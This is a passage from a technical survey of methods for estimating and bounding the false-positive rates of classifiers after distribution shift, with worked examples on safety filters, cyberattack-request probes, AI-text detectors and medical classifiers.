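Part of the separation may be due to overfitting. Each second classifier was trained on word counts from only 24 questions of one task and 16 of the other, and Afrin and Shihab did not hold out separate questions for calculating the weights. With so few examples and so many different words, a classifier can separate almost any two sets of texts it was trained on. An analyst should therefore score each input with a version of the second classifier that was not trained on that input.

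The same collapse occurs with safety classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) estimated weights from the internal representations of four such classifiers. For three of them, the old and new inputs were perfectly separable and every weight fell to the lowest value allowed. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers per input helped. Leong's system gives a set of possible labels for each input, and on prompts from a later period, the share of sets containing the right label rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma.

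Compression makes the populations overlap by discarding information, which may include differences that affect the error rate. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) used results on competition mathematics problems to predict how GPT-4.1 would do on altered versions. They combined weighting with a model that predicts errors, which should give the right answer if either part is right. The prediction was still too optimistic, especially for problems whose underlying logic had changed. Under most of the text representations they tried, the original and harder problems overlapped almost perfectly, because the representations did not capture the change in logic.

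Weighting has worked better between similar collections. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predicted four CodeLlama models' scores on coding benchmarks by reweighting their results on other coding benchmarks. The predictions of code correctness were off by 1.1 percentage points on average. That error is small enough for predicting a benchmark score, but too large for estimating a filter's FPR of 0.1%.

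For AI-text detectors, collecting more benchmarks may not provide the missing inputs. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained on several benchmarks still did far worse on a new one than on those. A few labels from the target can help more than elaborate weights. Afrin and Shihab got their best results by adjusting the scores with 16 labelled answers from the new task.

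### Changing the share of positives

Many benchmarks are half positive, and developers sometimes resample them to a realistic prevalence. This corrects the precision but does not change the FPR, as in the pneumonia example. On 500 positives and 500 negatives, a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 99%. Reweighting the positives to 0.1% of the total lowers the precision to 8%, but the FPR is still 1%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that reweighting by class never changes the distribution within a class. An FPR reported as "adjusted for real-world prevalence" after such reweighting is therefore the same as the unadjusted FPR.

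Label-shift methods also estimate the target's class prevalence from unlabelled data. The method of Lipton and colleagues measures how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class in the corpus, then finds the class proportions that would produce the prediction rates seen on the target. With two classes, this is the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) use the classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. Their method starts from the corpus's prevalence and repeats two steps:

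1. Adjust the probability for each target input to the current estimate of prevalence. A message with an even chance of being positive in a half-positive corpus has a 1% chance if prevalence is 1%.
2. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate of prevalence.

The method stops when the estimate settles. It needs probabilities that match real frequencies, which modern neural networks often do not provide, as Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*. When the probabilities are corrected, the method has outperformed methods like that of Lipton and colleagues in experiments, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

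Both methods assume that the inputs within each class have not changed, so they can estimate prevalence and therefore precision, but not a new FPR. If the inputs have changed, the methods count extra false positives as real positives. Suppose prevalence stays at 0.1% but new kinds of harmless messages raise the FPR from 1% to 3%. The flag rate rises to 3.1%, and the method of Lipton and colleagues, which still uses the old FPR, gives an estimated prevalence of 2.3%. An operator relying on that estimate would believe that 68% of flags were correct, when the true figure is 3%.

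Afrin and Shihab also tested the method of Saerens and colleagues. It reduced the error when they simulated a change in prevalence alone, but on real pairs of tasks it increased the average error and made about half of the cases worse.

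## Estimates from the classifier's own confidence

Many classifiers give each input a probability of being positive, and these probabilities can be used to estimate the classifier's FPR. If a filter flags a message and gives it a 90% chance of being positive, the implied chance of a false positive is 10%. Adding up these chances over all the flags gives an expected number of false positives without any labelling. The estimate's accuracy depends on that of the probabilities, which developers usually check only on the labelled corpus.

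### Adding up the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated on a population if its probabilities match real frequencies there, so that 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are positive. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use calibrated scores to estimate all four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) on unlabelled data. They call the method confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). An input with score s is negative with probability 1 − s, so

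expected false positives = Σ (1 − sᵢ) over the flagged inputs

expected negatives = Σ (1 − sᵢ) over all inputs

and the estimated FPR is the first sum divided by the second.

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a million messages, and the average score is 0.25 for the flagged messages and 0.0001 for the rest. Summing one minus the score gives an estimated 750 negatives among the flagged messages and about 999,650 among all messages, so the estimated FPR is 0.075%. Since almost every message is negative, the estimate depends almost entirely on the scores of the flagged ones.

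The scores also give a margin of error. If each of 1,000 flags independently has a 25% chance of being correct, the number of false flags has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 14, and a 95% margin of error of about 27. When Kivimäki and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated classifiers, such intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the intervals account only for chance variation in the labels, not for errors in the scores, and the researchers accept that no real classifier is perfectly calibrated.

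### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose instead that the 1,000 flags have an average stated probability of 0.9. The method gives an estimate of 100 false flags, with a 95% interval of about 81 to 119. If only a quarter of the flags are truly positive, 750 are false. The operator would report an FPR of 0.01% when the real rate is 0.075%, and could not detect the error from the scores.

A change in prevalence can cause an even larger error. In a half-positive corpus, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the input is positive. If only 0.1% of real traffic is positive and the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged, the odds fall to 9 to 999, and about 991 of every 1,000 flags with that score would be false. The FPR does not change under this kind of shift, called label shift, so the benchmark rate would still be correct and the confidence-based estimate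 would be far too low.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight datasets, each with one test set from the original population and one from a shifted population. On the original populations, the average estimate of precision was within 1.4 percentage points of the true value for every dataset. The worst failure after a shift was on ASSISTments, which contains records from an online tutoring system. Precision fell from 93% to 51%, but the estimate was about 89%. The published figures imply that the FPR rose from 16% to 73%, while CBPE's estimate would have been roughly 39%, reflecting less than half of the increase.

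Errors in this direction are common. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) explains why average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. Averaging confidence in effect compares the classifier's probabilities with its own predicted labels, which fit those probabilities better than any other labels could. The paper's method instead compares the probabilities with the corpus's class proportions, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for radar. This works if prevalence is about the same in the corpus and the real-world data. If a misuse filter's corpus is half positive but only 0.1% of its traffic is positive, the method would treat nearly half of the traffic as missed positives.

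### Recalibrating for the target population

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct the probabilities before adding them up. Their method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), has four steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell labelled inputs from target inputs, and use it to give each labelled input an importance weight.
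2. Fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities on the labelled data, counting each example according to its weight.
3. Use the curve to convert the scores of the target inputs.
4. Add up the converted probabilities as in CBPE.

For example, suppose 1,000 labelled prompts have a score of 0.9. All 800 of the short ones are positive, but only half of the 200 long ones are, so the score matches the share of positives in the corpus. If short prompts have a weight of 0.25 and long ones a weight of 4, the weighted share of positives is (200 + 400) / 1,000, and PAPE converts the score to 0.6. The expected number of false positives among target prompts with this score is then four times as high, at 40% of them rather than 10%.

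Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks (such as income and employment) in each of 50 states. They trained five kinds of classifier on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and classifiers that did worse than chance, 959 dataset-model combinations and 36,557 batches remained. The table shows each method's average error, measured in standard errors (the typical chance variation between batches of this size).

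| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Chance variation alone would produce an average error of about 0.8, so PAPE had little room left to improve. Any of the three methods gave most of the gain over assuming no change, and PAPE slightly but consistently outperformed the other two.

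These results provide little evidence about how well a low FPR can be estimated. The researchers did not measure the FPR, and at a rate of 0.05%, a batch of 2,000 would contain only about one false positive. They also prove that for any measure that is an average over inputs, such as the share of all inputs that are false positives, PAPE's error cannot exceed the average error in the recalibrated probabilities. But if those probabilities are off by 0.5 percentage points on average, an estimated share of 0.05% is compatible with a true share anywhere from zero to 0.55%.

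PAPE assumes covariate shift, needs labelled examples of every kind of target input, and works best with few features. Census records suit it well. With free text, the second classifier may separate the two populations perfectly, which makes the weights useless, as Afrin and Shihab found.

### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that does not rely on the exact values of the probabilities. It uses the classifier's confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts. If the classifier is right on 95% of labelled inputs, the analyst finds the confidence level that 95% of those inputs exceed. If 90% of the target inputs exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy on the target is 90%. On a range of image and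 language benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

ATC estimates accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, but accuracy does not determine the FPR. If 0.1% of traffic is positive, a filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.9% and an FPR of zero. A filter that catches every positive can have the same accuracy with an FPR of about 0.1%.

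*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) extends ATC by using one confidence threshold for flagged inputs and another for unflagged ones. The first threshold gives an estimate of precision, and therefore of the number of false positives. The second gives an estimate of the number of true negatives. The FPR can then be estimated from these two counts.

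### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Flühmann and colleagues also directly tested FPR estimates. They trained classifiers to detect three conditions in chest X-rays from three public collections, and tested each classifier on its own collection and on the other two. They report errors in specificity, which are the same size as errors in the FPR. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

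| Method | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| ATC, fitted to specificity instead of accuracy | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| ATC with separate confidence levels | 0.2 | 3.1 |

An average error of 3.1 points may be tolerable for a medical test with an FPR of 20%, but it is 62 times the flag rate of Anthropic's production filter. Even the 0.2-point error when the population does not change is four times that rate.

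When the researchers varied only the prevalence, the true FPR stayed the same, but the estimates from CBPE and from ATC with separate levels changed. An operator using either method could therefore mistake a change in prevalence for a change in the FPR. The simpler version of ATC did better in this test, although it had done worse on the other collections.

Studies disagree about how much it helps to calibrate the scores on the labelled corpus first. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, found that calibration reduced the error in ATC's accuracy estimates from 13 to 45 percentage points to 2 to 16 points across three sets of medical images. Flühmann and colleagues found no consistent benefit for CBPE, even from calibrating each class separately.

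Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, report better results from calibrating each class separately. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so a single correction for both can make the estimates for each class worse. Their tool, MOVAL, uses separate corrections and combines several measures of confidence. In 6,572 test settings across six tasks, it reduced estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation (classifying each pixel of an image). The tests concentrated on changes in how images were acquired, such as a different scanner, which doesn't change the patient's diagnosis, whereas new users of a chatbot may change much more than the form of the input.

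No method is best in every case. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that average confidence often outperformed more complex methods under simulated covariate shift, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case. An operator without target labels cannot tell which method would have been best.

### Two worlds with the same data

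There is also a limit that no better method can remove. The argument has four premises:

1. A method that uses no target labels has only the labelled corpus, the unlabelled target inputs and the classifier's scores on both.
2. Two possible worlds can share all of these and still differ in the true labels of the target inputs.
3. The FPR depends on those labels, so it can differ between the two worlds.
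4. Given the same data, a method produces the same estimate.

So no such method can be right in both worlds. Garg and colleagues prove a version of this for accuracy and illustrate it with two worlds that differ only in the kind of shift.

The same can happen with the FPR. Suppose there are two kinds of messages, and a filter flags every message of one kind and none of the other. On a corpus that is half positives, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 1%. Its calibrated scores on that corpus are 0.989 for flagged messages and 0.092 for the others. In use, it flags 3,000 of 100,000 messages.

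| | If the shift is covariate shift | If the shift is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in use | 11.9% | 2.2% |
| False positives among the 3,000 flags | 33 | 978 |
| FPR | 0.04% | 1% |

The corpus, messages and scores are the same in both columns, so CBPE gives the same estimate, 0.04%, in both. That estimate is correct in the first world but too low by a factor of 27 in the second. The benchmark FPR is correct only in the second.

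Defenders of these methods can reply that an operator usually knows something about the shift. If the operator can assume covariate shift, that assumption rules out the second world and makes the estimate of 0.04% valid. Garg and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, which can be estimated under either kind of shift once the analyst knows which kind it is. The dispute is therefore about whether the assumption holds in a particular case.

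Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the filter's flag rate must lie between its FPR of 1% and its TPR of 90%, so a flag rate of 0.5% would rule out label shift. Covariate shift is harder to refute because it allows any mix of the inputs found in the corpus, so judging whether it holds also requires knowledge of the setting. In their paper on CBPE, Kivimäki and colleagues note that the relation between inputs and labels typically changes in adversarial settings such as fraud detection. Misuse filters also face adversaries, so covariate shift is a riskier assumption for them than for classifiers of census data.

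*CAVA* (2026) estimates precision without true labels by assuming that errors follow a uniform pattern. Its estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth on synthetic data that fitted this assumption, but 15 to 57 points too low on human-labelled data, where errors were concentrated on ambiguous images.

### What a few target labels add

Even a few labelled examples from the target data can distinguish between possibilities that unlabelled data cannot. In the example with two kinds of message, a random sample of 20 flags would contain on average about 6.5 false positives under label shift and 0.2 under covariate shift. The chance of finding no false positives under label shift is about 1 in 2,700.

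Reviewers' labels can also correct the estimate, through prediction-powered inference with the classifier's probabilities as the machine labels. Suppose again that 1,000 flags have an average probability of 0.9, which implies 100 false flags. If reviewers label a random 100 of the flags and find 75 false, the corrected estimate is 750 false flags, with a 95% margin of error of about 80. The probabilities narrow that margin only if they help separate the true flags from the false ones.

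The operator can use the same labels to recalibrate the scores, for example with the curves that Welinder and colleagues fit to each class's scores. The corrected probabilities give estimates for other thresholds, or for later batches from the same population, without further labelling. The probabilities can become inaccurate again when the population changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may stay confident in predictions that have become incorrect, and that checking its calibration requires new labels from time to time.

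## Setting a threshold that keeps to a false-positive budget

The methods so far estimate the FPR of a given threshold. Operators often start instead with a false-positive budget, such as flagging at most 1% of harmless messages, and need a threshold that keeps to it. To find one, they use a calibration set, a collection of negatives whose scores determine the threshold.

### The quantile rule

For a false-positive budget of 1% and 1,000 calibration negatives, the threshold should leave nine of them above it. The usual rule puts the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed, which leaves ten above it and slightly exceeds the budget. If a new negative comes from the same population as the 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. With ten calibration scores above the threshold, eleven of those places lie above it, so the chance of a false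 positive is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. With nine, the chance is 10/1,001, just under 1%. In general, for a budget α and n calibration negatives, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) derives this rule from conformal prediction, a family of methods that assume nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

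A threshold can miss its target FPR if it relies on an assumed shape for the score distribution. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) fitted a bell curve to the scores that the AI-text detector Binoculars gave to human-written passages, and set the threshold where the curve's top 5% began. The actual FPR was between 1.1% and 3.2%, rather than 5%, because the curve did not fit the scores at the extremes. Setting the threshold by ranking the scores avoids this problem.

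### Keeping the budget with confidence

The quantile rule keeps to the budget on average over the calibration sets an operator might draw. But the operator draws only one, and if it happens to contain too few high-scoring negatives, the threshold will be too low for as long as it is used.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them negative. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of its negatives scored above. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

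An operator who wants a firmer promise can set the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set. Let τ* be the score that exactly 1% of all negatives in the population exceed. The FPR is above 1% only if the threshold is below τ*, and that happens only if all n calibration scores fell below τ*. Each does so with probability 99%, so if they are independent, the chance of breaking the budget is 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

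n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

so the operator needs 299 negatives. A budget of 0.1% needs 2,995, and a budget of 0.05% needs 5,990. This is the rule of three in reverse.

Using the highest score as the threshold is stricter than necessary. With 299 negatives, the FPR averages 1/300, only a third of the budget, and the classifier misses attacks that a lower threshold would catch. The threshold also depends on a single example. If reviewers overlooked one obvious attack among the 299, its score would probably become the threshold, and the classifier would miss every attack that scored lower.

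With more negatives, the operator can leave some of them above the threshold. If r calibration scores lie above it, the FPR exceeds α only if at most r of the n scores were above τ*. The chance of that is at most

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Tong and colleagues use the largest r that keeps this sum at or below 5%. The table compares their method with the quantile rule for a budget of 1%.

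| Calibration negatives | Scores above threshold, quantile rule | Scores above threshold, 95% confidence | Average FPR, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 29 | 20 | 0.70% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 | 0.84% |

A small calibration set therefore reduces detection but does not put innocent users at greater risk of a false positive, as long as the operator follows this method. The calibration negatives must be independent of the classifier's training data, so Tong and colleagues train on half of the negatives and set the threshold with the other half. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee holds however few examples the classifier was trained on, although too few will make it worse at detection. If the calibration negatives come in clusters, such as several passages by each writer, the effective number is smaller.

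### Why a bound for every threshold is too loose

Another way to get a guarantee is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a sample can stray from that of its population. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, suggest it for calibrating a detector that learns only from safe text. If a share q of the n calibration scores lies above the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true FPR is at most

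q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

A margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 1.8 million calibration negatives. With 10,000 negatives the margin is 1.4 points, so the upper bound on the FPR would exceed 1% even if no calibration score exceeded the threshold.

The bound is this loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, including one that flags half of all negatives, where chance variation in the FPR is about 16 times larger than at a threshold that flags 0.1%. An operator who needs only one threshold can get a much tighter bound. If six of 6,000 calibration negatives (0.1%) score above that threshold, the method of Tong and colleagues gives 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.2%. The same guarantee from the general bound would require 1.8 million negatives. The general bound is useful mainly to someone with abundant data who wants to move the threshold freely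 afterwards.

### How widely real thresholds scatter

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested AI-text detectors on Kazakh writing and set thresholds for a nominal FPR of 1% on 391 human-written passages. If four of the 391 scores lie above the threshold, then in theory the true FPR would average 1.3% across random samples of that size and fall between 0.4% and 2.6% in 95% of them. For 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%, none of the 391 scores could lie above the threshold.

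Ozaman's final detector flagged 0.9% of 1,530 human test passages, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 2.7%. This interval accounts for chance in which passages were drawn for both calibration and testing. Accounting for the test passages alone would narrow it to about 0.5% to 1.5%. The narrower interval suits someone who will use this exact threshold, while the wider one shows what another developer might get by repeating the whole procedure.

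*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) reports similar variation for a watermark detector. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a developer hides in a model's output. Samaraweera and Shekhar took 1,000 responses without a watermark, set a threshold for a nominal 5% FPR on a random 200, and measured the FPR on the other 800. Over 20 such splits, the FPR averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. The share of watermarked responses detected averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

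All 1,000 responses came from the same source, so a change of population cannot explain the range. The standard deviation of the FPR was 1.82 percentage points, close to the 1.7 or so expected from chance alone. An operator who sets a threshold for a 5% FPR and later measures 8% may therefore have had bad luck with a small calibration set, even if the traffic is exactly as expected.

Janga and Zhan measured how the scatter shrinks with larger calibration sets, using artificial scores and a nominal FPR of 1%.

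| Calibration negatives | Middle 95% of true FPRs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

How much the false-positive rate differs from the budget, as a fraction of the budget, depends mostly on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. For the rate to fall within a fifth of the budget 95% of the time, about 96 scores must lie above the threshold. This requires about 9,600 negatives for a budget of 1%, and about 192,000 for a budget of 0.05%.

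In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this to their detector of AI-generated ideas by setting a threshold only where they expect at least 25 false positives in the calibration set. This keeps the FPR within about 40% of its target. With 80,000 human-written documents, the lowest FPR they can target is 0.03%.

### Weighted thresholds for a changed population

None of these guarantees applies if the population of negatives changes. If the calibration negatives come from a labelled corpus that differs from the traffic, an operator who knows how it differs can weight them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) gives each calibration example an importance weight and uses a weighted quantile. For a budget of 1%, the scores above the threshold make up 1% of the total weight rather than 1% of the examples. The threshold rises if hard negatives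 are more common in the traffic than in the corpus, and falls if easy ones are.

Suppose again that a benchmark has 900 short prompts with a weight of 0.44 and 100 long ones with a weight of 6. The weights add up to about 1,000, so the prompts that score above the threshold can have a total weight of about 10. One long prompt and a few short ones fit within that limit, but two long prompts don't, so the threshold depends heavily on the two highest-scoring long prompts in the benchmark. The exact rule also counts the new input's own weight toward the limit, so if that weight is 6, no long calibration prompt can score above the threshold.

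Weighting therefore makes the FPR more variable, according to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024). The guarantee also holds only on average and requires the true weights, which a second classifier can only estimate.

A guarantee with stated confidence is harder to get. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group has a weight of 21 and everything else has a weight of 0.99. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is only as strong as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, whereas the usual formula reduces the effective sample size by only about a sixth. The paper shows that a weighted quantile can give a guarantee with stated confidence if the operator aims for a false-positive rate below the budget.

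### Separate thresholds by length and type of text

If the operator can see which group an input belongs to, they can also calibrate a separate threshold for each group. This keeps each group's FPR within budget, and therefore the overall FPR too, whatever the mix of groups.

Length is an obvious way to group texts. The MultiMax probes had more false positives on long inputs, but many AI-text detectors average over tokens, which makes their scores more erratic on short texts. Janga and Zhan show that if a threshold lies z standard deviations above the average human score at length n₀, and only the spread of the scores changes with length, the FPR at length n is

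FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a nominal 1%, z is 2.33. At half the original length the FPR is 5%, and at a quarter it is 12%.

They tested this on English passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, cut to various lengths. Their detectors included Binoculars and log-likelihood, which measures how probable the text is under a language model. The table shows the results when they set a threshold for a nominal 5% false-positive rate on 200-token passages and used it at every length. The last two columns show how much AI-written text each detector caught when each length had its own threshold.

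| Length in tokens | Binoculars, FPR | Log-likelihood, FPR | Binoculars, detection | Log-likelihood, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Log-likelihood showed the opposite pattern from Binoculars because short human texts score much lower on average, which outweighs the wider spread of their scores. Setting a separate threshold for each text length corrected both detectors. Over 300 random splits of the data, the average FPR was between 4.9% and 5.1% at every length, although the rate in any one split could be about 1.7 percentage points higher or lower.

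The groups have to be narrow. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, the FPR of Binoculars still ranged from 10.6% on the shortest passages to 1.4% on the longest. Grouping by length also did not correct for differences between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, log-likelihood wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of the news.

A correct FPR doesn't make a detector useful. At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged 4.8% of human-written passages and 3.7% of AI-written ones. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should report "not enough text" at any length where its detection rate is clearly below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would give verdicts.

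### One threshold that must pass in every section

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) keeps a single threshold but tests it on each kind of text. The detector is for websites with several sections, such as news, reviews and a forum. Cui, Meng and Tang set the threshold for a nominal FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 human-written texts from eight sections. They then ran the detector on another 7,521 human texts, 1,000 from each section except reviews, which had 521. A detector passes only if the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is at most 1% in every section and overall.

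This test allows up to four false positives in a section of 1,000 texts but only one among the 521 reviews. A detector whose true FPR is above 1% in any section has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test does not show that each section meets the nominal 0.1%, because even a section with no false positives among 1,000 texts would have an upper limit of 0.3%.

| Detector | Attacked and ordinary AI text detected | False positives in 7,521 | Highest upper limit in any section | Passes |
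|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, cleaned text | 50.5% | 7 | 0.91% | Yes |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | 0.91% | Yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | 1.44% | No |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 82.8% | 7 | 1.20% | No |
| RADAR | 0.3% | 2 | 1.20% | No |

NormDetect had the highest detection rate of the detectors that passed, but which detectors passed may have depended partly on luck. An upper limit of 1.20% corresponds to two false positives among the 521 reviews. DeBERTa-v3, which caught far more AI text than any other detector, therefore seems to have failed by one review. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% on reviews would have about a 10% chance of two or more false positives in a sample that size.

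A threshold can also miss the budget because of chance in the calibration set. If a threshold leaves three of 3,000 scores above it, the true FPR can easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.29%. Fast-DetectGPT's rate of 0.28% is within that range, so chance could explain its failure. When Cui and colleagues adjusted NormDetect's threshold so that it also gave 21 false positives, the two detectors' detection rates were within a percentage point of each other. They also redrew the calibration data twice, and NormDetect passed both times.

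### Fairness and sample size

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes far more data. For 95% confidence in an FPR of at most 1% in each of eight groups, an operator needs 299 negatives per group, or 2,392 in all. For 95% confidence that all eight groups keep to the budget at once, the operator can allow each group a 0.6% chance of exceeding it, which takes 505 negatives per group. With a budget of 0.1%, eight groups need about 24,000 negatives in all, even if the 95% confidence applies only to each group separately.

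Separate thresholds can also transfer poorly to new kinds of text. Rajendhran and colleagues compared one threshold for all documents with separate thresholds for eight formats, such as news and academic writing, each set for an FPR of 1%. On 504 reviews by human experts, the single threshold gave an FPR of 2.6% and the separate ones gave 12.1%. The threshold for the format that the system assigned to these reviews must have been looser than the single one. The looser threshold also raised the detection rate on one set of AI-written peer reviews from 74% to 85%. But separate thresholds did not produce fewer false positives on any of the outside collections of human writing.

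A single threshold can also be unfair, because it can lead to many more false accusations in some groups than in others. Separate thresholds for each group even out the false accusations, but two essays with the same score can then get different verdicts because of who wrote them. Separate thresholds also don't even out detection rates. If a detector is worse at recognising honest work by non-native speakers, a threshold that protects them from false accusations will also miss more of those who cheat.

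A university would have to know each student's group to apply a separate threshold to each one. It can measure an essay's length directly, but it would have to ask about a student's native language or guess it, and students would have a reason to claim whichever group had the more lenient threshold. Raising a single threshold until even the worst-affected group is within the false-positive budget avoids this problem, but it catches less AI-written work by everyone else.

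Separate thresholds therefore seem easiest to justify for properties of the text, such as its length or language. For properties of the writer, a single threshold that the university has tested on every group seems easier to defend. The university still needs enough negatives from each group for that test, but it can collect them once from volunteers and doesn't need to assign every student to a group.

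### Weighing errors instead of setting a budget

A classifier that flags nothing keeps to any false-positive budget. One detector in Ozaman's study flagged none of the Kazakh passages, whether written by humans or machines. A budget therefore needs a detection goal as well, and the operator usually wants to catch as many positives as the budget allows.

The alternative is to weight each error rate by how serious that kind of error is, then choose the threshold that minimises the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues do this for their probes of cyberattack requests. They give a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the FPR on hard negatives. They explain that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, but consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally.

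With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if each extra percentage point of FPR on ordinary prompts comes with at least ten more points of detection. The weights apply to rates rather than numbers of messages, so this doesn't necessarily put ordinary users' convenience above stopping attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, one percentage point of the harmless messages is about 10,000 times as many messages as one percentage point of the attacks. The weights then imply that missing one attack is as bad as wrongly flagging about 1,000 ordinary messages. If one message in 100 is an attack, the ratio is only about ten to one. An operator who used the same weights on a service with a different prevalence would therefore be making a different trade-off between missed attacks and false flags.

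In an earlier version of the work, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. This led to fewer false positives but let far too many attacks through, so they raised the weight to 5. The table shows results for the kind of probe they selected for further experiments. They chose the best of 100 training runs under each weighting, so both the probe and the threshold may differ between the two weightings.

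| Error rate | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| FPR, hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| FPR, very long inputs | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The weights also affect which classifier ranks best. With a weight of 5 on missed attacks, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error of the sixteen classifiers. It ranks eighth when that weight is 1, although its error rates are the same in both comparisons.

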